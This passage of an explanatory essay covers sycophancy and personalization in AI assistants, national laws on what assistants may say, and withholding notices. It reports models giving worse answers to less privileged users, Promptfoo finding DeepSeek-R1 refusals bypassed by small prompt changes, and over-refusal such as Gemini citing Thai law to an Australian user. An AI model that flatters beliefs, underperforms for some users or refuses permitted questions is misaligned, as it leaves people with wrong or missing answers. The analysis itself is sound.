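The gains are large, and personal answers get only slightly worse. But the very low starting scores partly reflect the instructions, which told the models to answer from the chat history even when it didn't contain the answer. A commercial assistant would not normally receive such an instruction with a factual question. The models are also small, and the researchers picked questions that were likely to confuse them. The experiment shows that the steering method can undo a severe distortion, but it doesn't measure how often such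 distortions occur in ChatGPT or Claude.

Sun and colleagues also used small models as students and larger ones as their teachers. The students' final answers were on average 10.5% less accurate after lessons from a personalized teacher than from an ordinary one, and steering recovered 7 points of this. But the researchers told the ordinary teacher to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation for a beginner, and the personalized teacher to give a concise answer based on the chat history. The shorter lessons may explain part of the gap.

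### Do some people get worse answers?

Sycophancy changes answers according to what a user believes, but a profile can also make answers worse because of who the user appears to be. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested this by placing a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The models tended to do worse when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The study counted refusals separately, and it classed a model as withholding information if the model answered a question correctly for some users but not for others. The models are now old, and few real users begin with a biography, but stored memories can give a model much the same information.

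More recently, in *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test with questions about emotions, such as how a man is likely to feel about an unexpected promotion. They removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the reader's background. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a user profile, 80.1% with the profile of a wealthy, well-connected user, and 77.4% with that of a disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6%.

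Giving Claude any profile lowered its score by far more than the gap between rich and poor users. That gap was 2.7 points, which is less than one question per user on the shortened 33-question test. Four of the 15 models showed no significant change when they received a profile. The test doesn't measure factual knowledge, but its questions have the same correct answer for every user, so nothing in a profile should have affected the models' answers.

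### When tailoring helps

The answers to some questions, such as "When do I have to register to vote?" and "Can I take ibuprofen?", depend on facts about the user that the question leaves out. Doctors usually advise people with chronic kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen because it can reduce blood flow to the kidneys. An assistant that remembers a user's kidney disease should warn her, even if she forgets to mention it.

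A familiar example can also make a difficult idea easier to follow. If a security guard asks why most positive results in a test for a rare disease can be false alarms, an assistant might describe a scanner that beeps at thousands of harmless bags for every dangerous one. For a beekeeper, it might use an example about a hive parasite. The share of false alarms in the medical test stays the same whichever example the assistant uses.

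People don't always prefer personalized answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants took questions they had asked ChatGPT and compared answers that used memories about them with answers that didn't. They preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time, the one without them 41.9% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases. When the researchers told the models to use personal details wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so it provides little evidence about answers where personalization is barely noticeable. It also found that model judges favoured the personalized answers much more often than the participants did, so a developer who relies on such judges could conclude that users want more personalization than they do.

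### One vaccine question from two people

One possible rule for personalized answers is "same claims and same confidence, different explanation". Suppose a nurse and a parent who distrusts vaccines both ask whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism and whether it is safe. Both answers should include three claims:

- The evidence that the vaccine does not cause autism is very strong. A Danish study of 657,461 children found no increase in autism among those who had received it.
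- The vaccine can cause a fever, and about one child in 3,000 to 4,000 has a seizure from it. These seizures are frightening but rarely do lasting harm.
- Measles itself is much more dangerous than the vaccine.

The nurse might want the study's statistics. The rate of autism among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The parent might care more about why so many families suspect a link. Parents often first notice signs of autism in a child's second year, soon after the first dose, so the two events can seem connected. The parent might also want to know that the 1998 paper behind the scare described only 12 children, and that the journal later retracted it.

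The assistant would break the rule if it told the nurse "no" and the parent "most experts don't think so", because the parent would think the evidence was weaker. It would also break the rule if it told only the nurse about seizures, perhaps to avoid alarming the parent. A parent who later learned of the risk would have a new reason to distrust the assistant.

The example also shows that the rule cannot require identical claims, since only the parent reads about the retracted paper and only the nurse reads the confidence interval. A workable version would apply only to claims that could change a reader's conclusion. An assistant or auditor can list these claims before looking at the user's profile, then check that each answer states them with the same certainty.

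The rule should let an assistant learn from its users. If the parent cites a new study, the assistant should read it. If the study is good, the assistant should change its confidence and give the nurse the same revised answer. Neither the parent's distrust of vaccines nor the nurse's job is evidence about vaccines.

### Which safeguards work?

Researchers have tested several ways to keep a user's beliefs out of factual answers. The studies in the table used different tests, so their percentages are not comparable.

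| Safeguard | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be wrong (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy on science fell from 4.3% to 2.4% | Recall of useful details fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Store the assistant's words as well as the user's (Bensal and colleagues) | 4.3% to 2.2% | Notes often mixed up who had said what |
| Store a summary of the whole exchange (Bensal and colleagues) | 4.3% to 1.3% | No way to update old summaries |
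| Use only memories whose text closely matches the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy in difficult cases fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
| Steer the activations (Sun and colleagues) | Llama's factual accuracy rose from 8.8% to 80.4% | Requires access to the model's internals |

Better notes look like the most practical improvement, since summaries reduced sycophancy without harming recall. Filtering by relevance is less promising. When Pulipaka and colleagues had another model choose the relevant memories, sycophancy hardly changed. This makes sense, because a mistaken belief about a topic is usually relevant to questions about it. Amina's note about the death toll, for example, closely matches her question about it. A better filter would separate circumstances, such as kidney disease, from opinions and beliefs.

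Developers can also train a model to ignore irrelevant profiles. Fang and colleagues did this with two small models, using only 500 examples. In one model, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and the model's emotional test score rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

Another approach is to answer first without the profile and adapt the wording afterwards. For Amina, the assistant would separate her question from the conversation, add only the circumstances that the answer depends on, and draft a reply with both death tolls and the evidence for each. It would then use her profile to adjust the language and examples. Finally, it would compare the two versions and reject the second if a claim had disappeared or become less certain. This would also work when the model infers a user's politics during a conversation,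 because the first draft would not draw on the earlier discussion.

None of these studies tested the full procedure, although the steering method does something similar inside the model by removing the effect of the history. Answering twice takes more time and money, and the check could miss a subtle change of emphasis. The assistant would also have to recognise which circumstances matter before writing the first draft. If it left out the kidney disease, the patient would get a general answer that could harm her.

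Users can partly protect themselves. La Banca (2026), reporting on Brazilian research into how models mirror users' politics, passes on a researcher's advice to ask for more balanced answers. That can help with questions of opinion, but asking for "both sides" can also make an assistant treat a documented atrocity as an open question. For a factual question, it is safer to start a new chat with memory and custom instructions switched off, ask in neutral words, and compare the answer with the personalized one. Answers also vary by chance, so it helps to ask more than once.

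## What do governments require assistants to say or withhold?

Amina can still learn how many people died in a massacre if the law only forbids an assistant to deny it, but not if the law forbids any discussion of it. The table therefore groups legal demands by how they affect the assistant's answer, regardless of what kind of government makes them.

| Demand | Example | Could an assistant still give Amina both death tolls? |
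|---|---|---|
| Avoid a subject or a kind of criticism | China's ban on generated content that harms the country's image | Often not |
| Don't make a false or hateful claim | Germany's ban on Holocaust denial | Yes |
| Protect a person's data or reputation | European rights to correct or erase personal data | Yes, though it might leave out a name |
| Add text | South Korea's duty to label AI output | Yes |
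| Be accurate | A proposed American policy against secretly "steering" answers | Yes, and secretly leaving one out might be deceptive |

### China's rules and tests before release

China's main law on AI assistants, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023 and covers services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values and bans content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. It also requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

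A provider whose service could shape public opinion must also assess the service's safety and file it with the regulator. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* update for November and December 2025 reports that the regulator had added 73 generative AI services to its list.

The Measures ban broad categories of content and do not list forbidden questions. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, gives companies more detail. It took effect in November 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it.

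The controls begin with the training data. A company must sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that mainly covers 29 listed risks. A source can be an entire domain name, so a company would have to reject a foreign newspaper's whole site if 6% of its pages carried banned reports. The company must then filter the data it keeps.

After a company trains a model, at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. This test applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company that passes may still need a filter to catch the answers that fail.

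The standard also restricts refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. In February 2024 the committee responsible for the standard had published a technical document with numerical targets. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second set had to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company's assistant therefore has to discuss some political subjects in a way the regulator accepts, rather than avoid politics altogether.

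On accuracy, the standard calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two agree on the boiling point of water. But if newspapers in Amina's country could print only the official death toll, most people there might believe that 40 people died, and a model could match mainstream perception by repeating the wrong number.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators can use it when they review a filing. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

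China has since added more requirements. A mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In January 2026, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fines for companies that fail to remove banned content. Separate rules for AI companions, with their own list of banned content, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*. Providers must assess a companion's safety before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that these rules exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, so the 2023 Measures still govern most factual questions.

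### How Chinese models answer restricted questions

In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched it begin an answer about Tiananmen Square, then delete the text and suggest another subject. A filter had evidently removed what the model wrote. But the model also withholds answers by itself. Without using the app, the testing company Promptfoo sent 1,360 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1, and counted refusals in about 85% of cases. Promptfoo chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so this isn't the refusal rate in ordinary use. It also found that small changes to a prompt often got round the refusal.

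A model may contain information that it leaves out of its answers. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions about roughly 300 censored subjects, using about 40,000 prompts, and released the result for anyone to download. The retrained model answered those questions openly and reasoned about as well as before. Some of the information may have come from the new training, but the ease of the change suggests that much of it was already in the model.

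False answers are a separate problem from refusals. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The center has an obvious interest in a result that favors American models, but Pan and Xu's results for DeepSeek are consistent with its finding.

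The Chinese model BaiChuan refused most of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, which is hard to square with a rule that a model should answer everything except obviously extreme or provocative questions. One explanation is that officials treat more questions as dangerous than the standard implies. Another is that companies refuse more than they have to, because the law is vague and the penalties are lopsided. Suppose an answer that angers officials costs a company 1,000 times as much as an unnecessary refusal, and q is the chance that it angers them. Refusing is cheaper when:

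1,000q > 1 − q

A company would refuse a question whenever the chance that answering it brings trouble is above about 0.1%. At that level, it would refuse nearly a thousand harmless questions to avoid one that brings trouble. An auditor can't distinguish this caution from compliance with a direct order, since both produce the same refusal.

### Turkey and Grok

Turkey used an existing law and a court order to block access to some of Grok's posts on X. An Ankara court issued the order on 9 July 2025, after prosecutors said Grok had insulted President Erdogan, his late mother, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Insulting the president is punishable by up to four years in prison. The Turkish law professor Yaman Akdeniz said the order covered about 50 posts and that Turkey was the first country to censor Grok. Grok itself remained available, but the transport minister said the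 government could ban it entirely if necessary.

Many of the posts were vulgar abuse, which Grok had begun producing after xAI changed its instructions that month, so the case doesn't show that Turkey forbade a particular fact. But the law on insults doesn't clearly separate abuse from unflattering truth. If Amina's president had ordered the shooting, an assistant that said so might be at risk under a similar law. To avoid a national ban, a company could withhold more about him than the court had asked.

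### Bans on Holocaust denial

Under Germany's criminal code, people who publicly deny or play down the Holocaust in a way that could disturb the peace face up to five years in prison. France has banned Holocaust denial since 1990. The United States has no such law, and its Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

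In November 2025 Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the reply to an existing investigation of X. In later replies, Grok called the claim an error. Because Grok answers in public threads, its replies can fall under laws on public statements more easily than an assistant's replies in a private chat.

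Germany and Turkey both make some statements punishable by prison. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial is narrower, because a user can still ask how many people the Nazis murdered, how historians know, and what deniers claim. The law also exempts teaching, research and reporting. An assistant that answers accurately is unlikely to break it, but in a country that restricts discussion of an event, an accurate answer puts the company at legal risk.

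Such bans can still do harm when a filter enforces them crudely. An assistant may refuse to explain a denier's argument to a student who wants to rebut it, even though the law would permit the answer. A state could also use similar bans to protect its own distorted accounts of other events, and punish Boris for saying that 300 people died.

European judges have set some limits on governments' power to punish historical falsehoods. Switzerland convicted the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie", but in 2015 the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The same court had refused to protect Holocaust denial in an earlier case. Its Perinçek decision depended partly on the context and likely effect of what he said, so an assistant could hardly tell from the historical evidence alone which falsehoods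 are illegal in Europe.

### Personal data in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to statements about identifiable people. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Article 16 lets people have errors corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in some circumstances. The right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information, so a general could not automatically have information about his part in a shooting erased.

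Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the story. The group argued that the false claim might still be in the model.

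In an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, noyb said OpenAI had offered to block answers that included the person's name but could not correct the date alone. Such a block can also hide accurate information. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever its response would have included "David Mayer", a name that thousands of people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also stopped at the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had once falsely described as a criminal convicted in a bribery scandal. Hood had exposed the scandal, and the block kept users from learning that as well.

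In 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities said that warning users that an assistant makes mistakes is useful but isn't enough to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement. This is stricter than the approach American regulators have proposed.

### Labels

Other laws require companies to add text but don't change the facts an assistant gives. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI and to label what it generates. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. Under this law Amina would learn that a machine wrote "40", which might encourage her to check it, but she wouldn't learn that the machine had left out another number.

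### The American proposal on accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has proposed treating some changes to AI answers as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, an executive order from President Trump told the agency to explain when this law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the order gave the agency 90 days. The proposal came out on 1 July, more than six months after the order.

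According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC holds that companies have "explicitly and implicitly" advertised their systems as producing the best output they reasonably can. Users believe these claims, and the proposal cites one developer's finding that people accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. On this argument, users reasonably expect accuracy, so a company that secretly trains a model to pursue something else, such as correcting "historical injustices" in a factual answer, has probably misled them.

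The theory covers deliberate choices. It doesn't treat ordinary mistakes, or "hallucinations", as deceptive, though a company that lied about how often they happen could still face legal action. Holmen's case would therefore probably fall outside the theory. European law, however, applies to false personal data even when nobody intended the error.

A company can pursue other aims if it discloses them clearly to users, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a line "buried in terms of service" might not be enough. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. It is less clear whether a general statement that answers comply with local law would be enough.

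Under the FTC's proposal, complying with a state law would not excuse deception, and a state law requiring deception might be invalid because it conflicts with federal law. The main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the FTC (2026) says appears to "coerce" companies into altering output to advance the state's ideological objectives. The original act required companies to take care that their systems did not discriminate. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced it on 14 May, before the proposal appeared. The new law mainly requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The Justice Department has asked to join that suit, according to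 EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

The FTC is concerned that the new law could still make developers liable for discrimination by their customers, and so push them to change their models' output. Even so, Colorado is a weak example of a state forcing an assistant to say something false, because its law covers decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans, where the system is often predicting something nobody knows in advance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. If a lender's model underestimates how reliably one group repays its loans, for example, correcting that error would make the model both fairer and more accurate.

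### Who would judge accuracy?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In a joint submission, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), EFF and the two groups named in the title argue that it would make a government agency the judge of which answers are accurate enough. They say few Americans would call it consumer protection if an agency announced that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer.

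The groups also argue that no unaltered model exists for a company to return to, because developers have to choose what counts as a good answer when they turn a model into a usable assistant. They say a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but calling a whole model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate. They add that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines.

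In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He said the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting such answers as neutral fact. But a ranking of presidents is a judgement, so there was no correct order that the chatbots could have withheld.

Opposition to the FTC's proposal crosses political lines. Besides the digital rights groups, its opponents include civil rights organisations, in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), and the libertarian Cato Institute, where Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn in *Public Comment re* against replacing many regulators with one. On the other side, the Washington think tank FDD argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning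 the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people use them for medical, legal and financial guidance. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply to critics that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution doesn't protect, rather than editorial judgement.

The two sides disagree less about the simplest cases than their language suggests. The joint submission accepts that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm. Suppose a company advertises that its assistant gives the same facts in every country, then secretly removes the figure of 300 from some people's answers. An investigator could compare the advertisement with the answers without deciding how many protesters died. The proposal goes well beyond such cases because it relies on an implied promise of the best possible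 output. To enforce that promise, the FTC would have to decide what the best output was, and the comparison with newspapers is hard to answer on that point.

Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal on 31 August. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* points out that the president can now fire the two commissioners who approved it whenever he chooses, so they may follow his priorities closely. The FTC could adopt a final statement, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* lists subpoenas, formal rules and lawsuits among its other options.

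### Pressure without a law

Officials can also influence answers without passing a law or going to court. Americans call this jawboning, and the joint submission warns that the FTC's vague terms would encourage it. A company that doesn't know what the FTC means by "ideological" may change its model after a phone call from an official who could investigate it.

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. An Indian minister said publicly that the answer broke the country's law. Days later, the government issued an advisory telling large platforms to get permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public, but it dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. Around the same time, Google announced that Gemini would decline many questions about elections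 in India, citing caution. The minister's complaint may have prompted this, but Google was also restricting election answers in other countries, so it may have done so anyway.

Governments can also discourage companies from complying with foreign laws. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies by letter that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government might violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. A government can also bargain as a customer or business partner, as the United Arab Emirates might over the version of ChatGPT planned for that country.

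Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often officials ask them to change what their assistants say. Google and Meta have for years published counts of government demands to remove search results or posts, and OpenAI publishes counts of demands for users' data. No major AI company appears to publish a comparable count of requests to change its assistant's answers. Counting public cases would miss the requests that companies granted quietly.

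Even when a government's request is known, it is hard to show that it changed a particular answer. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), plaintiffs who said that the Biden administration had pressed social networks to remove their posts lost at the Supreme Court, largely because they couldn't show that the pressure had caused the removals or was likely to cause more. A removed post at least has a date and an author, but if a company adjusts an assistant's training after meeting with officials, its answers to thousands of questions may change slightly, with no record that a user could find.

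### One map, two laws

An assistant that draws maps can face laws that contradict each other. India's Criminal Law (Amendment) Act of 1961 bans maps that depart from the country's official borders, with a penalty of up to six months in prison. The official map puts Arunachal Pradesh, a state in the eastern Himalayas, inside India. China's Map Management Regulations, in force since 2016, require maps to follow the Chinese government's standard for national borders, which puts most of the same territory inside China. An assistant that shows all of Arunachal Pradesh as Indian therefore follows Indian law but breaks China's rules.

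Officials enforce these rules. In 2019, Chinese customs officers in Qingdao destroyed nearly 30,000 world maps, partly because of how they showed the border with India, although the maps were meant for export. It is less clear whether a map that an assistant draws for one person counts as published. If it does, a company that serves both countries must draw two different maps or none to obey both laws.

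## What should an assistant do when the law forbids a true answer?

Suppose Amina's government orders the company behind her assistant to stop giving the independent death toll of 300. The company can obey in several ways, fight the order in court, or stop offering the assistant in her country.

| Response | What Amina reads when she asks how many people died | What she will probably believe |
|---|---|---|
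| State the official falsehood | "Forty people died." | Forty people died. |
| Omit silently | "The government put the death toll at 40." | Forty people died, and no serious source disputes it. |
| Refuse without a reason | "I can't discuss this event." | The subject is sensitive, or the assistant is faulty. |
| Omit with a withholding notice | "The government put the death toll at 40. The law in your country required us to remove other estimates." | Other estimates exist, but she doesn't know what they are. |
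| Restrict only users in her country | Any of the answers above, while Boris and Clara get both tolls | The same as above, unless she hears from someone abroad. |
| Contest the order | Both tolls, if a court suspends the order during the case | About 300 people died. |
| Leave the market | Nothing | Whatever her next source tells her. |

In a withholding notice, the company tells the user that it has left something out, and why. It can combine the notice with other responses. For example, it can show the notice only in Amina's country while challenging the order in court.

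### Is silence better than a lie?

"Forty people died" and "The government put the death toll at 40" would probably leave Amina with the same belief, but only the first sentence is false. Many people would say the company does less wrong by choosing the second.

Lying does seem worse than staying silent. A liar uses the listener's trust to give her a false belief, while someone who says nothing leaves her with the evidence she already had. People can also always avoid lying, but they can't tell everyone everything. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, yet he didn't think people had to volunteer all they knew. A company under a censorship law can often decline to repeat the government's claim even when it cannot lawfully publish a more accurate one.

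But leaving something out can communicate too. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice imagined a tutor whose reference for a student seeking a philosophy job mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Every word is true, but the reader will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because otherwise the tutor would have praised his work. Amina asked how many people died, so she will take 40 as the best figure the assistant has.

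Jennifer Saul goes further in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), arguing that misleading people is not in general better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a man wants to kill a dinner guest who has a peanut allergy. He cooks with peanut oil and truthfully tells her that he didn't put any peanuts in, and he is as guilty as if he had lied.

How badly a silent omission misleads Amina depends on how much she trusts the assistant. Suppose she has heard rumours, and thinks there is a 50% chance that credible researchers have contradicted the official toll. Let t be the chance, in her view, that the assistant would mention such a count if one existed. When she reads an answer that gives only the official figure, her estimate falls to:

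P(a rival count exists | the answer gives only 40) = (1 − t) / (2 − t)

If t is 0.9, her estimate falls from 50% to about 9%. An outright lie would lower it only a little further, to about 5%, if the assistant told her that no rival count existed and she thought there was only a 5% chance it would say so when one did. But if she expects the assistant to keep quiet about such things, and t is only 0.2, its silence lowers her estimate only to about 44%. Silent omission therefore does the most harm when the assistant has a reputation for candour.

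A false number is still worse than a silent omission in one way, because people quote it, websites copy it and later models may learn it. In another way it is less dangerous. If Boris shows Amina good evidence that 300 people died, she can see that "Forty people died" was wrong, whereas a company can defend a silent omission by pointing out that every sentence was true. A ban on lying is a sensible minimum, but omissions can still mislead Amina just as badly.

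### What a notice adds

Suppose the assistant shows a notice every time it removes a rival count. It also shows one in a quarter of the cases where no such count exists, because it has removed something else, such as an officer's name. When Amina sees the notice, her estimate rises to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%

A notice on every answer would not tell Amina this. Google uses a nearly blanket notice in Europe, where people can ask it to stop listing certain pages in searches for their names. It shows a line about possible removals under most searches for a person's name, which protects private people by hiding who has made a request. A similar line on every answer about the shooting would leave Amina's estimate at 50%, which is less useful than 80% but much better than 9%.

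Since 2016, a web standard has let sites return error code 451 when a legal demand prevents them from showing a page. Under the standard, the site should also explain who made the demand, which law it relied on, and which people and pages it covers. An assistant legally barred from answering could give the same details in a sentence or two.

It is hard to describe what is missing. "We removed higher estimates of the death toll" almost reveals the forbidden information, and a court might treat it as a breach of the order, but "We removed some content" gives Amina too little to search for. "We removed casualty estimates from sources outside the government" is a reasonable compromise.

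A model should not write this message by itself. In the Oversight Board's tests, Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insults to the monarchy. The request came from Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply. The reply looked like a withholding notice, but no law in the user's country required the refusal.

The notice is more reliable if it comes from the software that removed the content. The assistant could draft a full answer and pass it to a separate program, which would remove whatever the user's country forbids, write the notice and record the removal. If the developer instead trains the model never to mention 300, no program can detect what is missing from a particular answer, and Boris and Clara may lose the figure too. Removal by a separate program is also easier to undo if a court strikes down the law.

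Notices may prompt people to look elsewhere. China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, and William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that the block led many Chinese users to get software for evading it, which they then used to visit other sites that China had censored for years. But access alone may not be enough. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free software for reaching blocked sites. Nearly half didn't use it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news unless the researchers had also encouraged them to read it. Amina is already curious about the shooting, so a notice might be enough encouragement for her. Neither study tested notices in an assistant.

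### OpenAI's promise

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI published a statement on how it adapts ChatGPT to individual countries. The company promises to keep the facts the same everywhere. It also says that when the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT will state in each affected response what type of information it removed and why, but not the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify anything it adds. If Amina's government required the sentence "Reports of higher tolls are foreign propaganda", she would at least learn that it was an addition.

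The promises to keep facts the same and to provide notices conflict slightly, because an answer without the figure of 300 has a different balance of facts even if it carries a notice. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec resolves this with an exception for legal compliance. The company is in effect promising to keep the facts the same unless the law prevents it, and to disclose the omission when it does. The promise of a notice mentions only legal requirements. If an official asks for a change over the phone and the company agrees, it has not promised to tell anyone.

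These principles apply only to services that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. Outside developers and organizations that manage ChatGPT accounts for their members don't have to follow them. OpenAI reasons that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This helps little in a country that blocks those products, or when a pupil's school provides a different version.

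One localized version is already near this boundary. OpenAI is piloting a ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, so the consumer promises may not strictly cover it. The danger is small in Estonia, which has a free press, and the pilot could even show how localization should work. A history lesson for Estonian students can spend far more time on the Soviet annexation of 1940 than a lesson for Brazilians would, while giving the same facts about it.

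The Estonian pilot is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme for which OpenAI set an initial goal of ten projects with countries or regions. Other governments will want their own versions, and some restrict speech much more than Estonia does.

### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its statement, the news site Semafor reported on a more difficult project. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that the company was working on with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

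OpenAI officials told Semafor that this version was for the government's use. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, which would tell users when Emirati law restricted an answer. If so, the project doesn't break the promise to consumers. But civil servants write letters, briefings and school materials. If the government version left out a death toll, the omission could reach people who never saw the chatbot, without any notice that something was missing. A chatbot can follow a political line without stating false facts, and the article doesn't describe how this one would handle a disputed event.

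OpenAI also says it will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", and this rule covers all deployments, including national ones. A version that hid a massacre from voters might break the rule, though the company hasn't explained how it would apply it to a government's political line. *Our approach to the Model Spec* promises that OpenAI won't compromise objectivity through hidden instructions, but this is of little help here because, according to Albergotti, the company adapts models for local markets through further training.

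The article also describes a notice that could do harm. If a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone who asked about gay rights might read that the request violated the law. Asking a question is not promotion, and the message could frighten people out of asking legal questions. The notice should explain that the law limits the company's answer, unless the question itself is illegal.

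By November OpenAI had expanded the partnership by signing four agreements in Abu Dhabi. One covers a project that uses AI to help officials check permit applications, starting with food imports. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), a report from the state news agency, says that officials can trace each check to the rule behind it. It does not mention a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE or any content rules, so it is unclear what became of the version that Semafor described. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the start of the partnership to early 2026, around the time of Semafor's report.

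The agreement that matters most for shared facts is a five-year deal under which Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will help bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). A notice that information has been withheld matters more to a pupil using an assistant to learn what happened in a war than to an official using one to inspect a shipment of rice. Yet the pupil may be using a product that the consumer promises don't cover. If the software can identify the regulation behind a permit decision, it should also be able to identify the law that made it omit a death toll.

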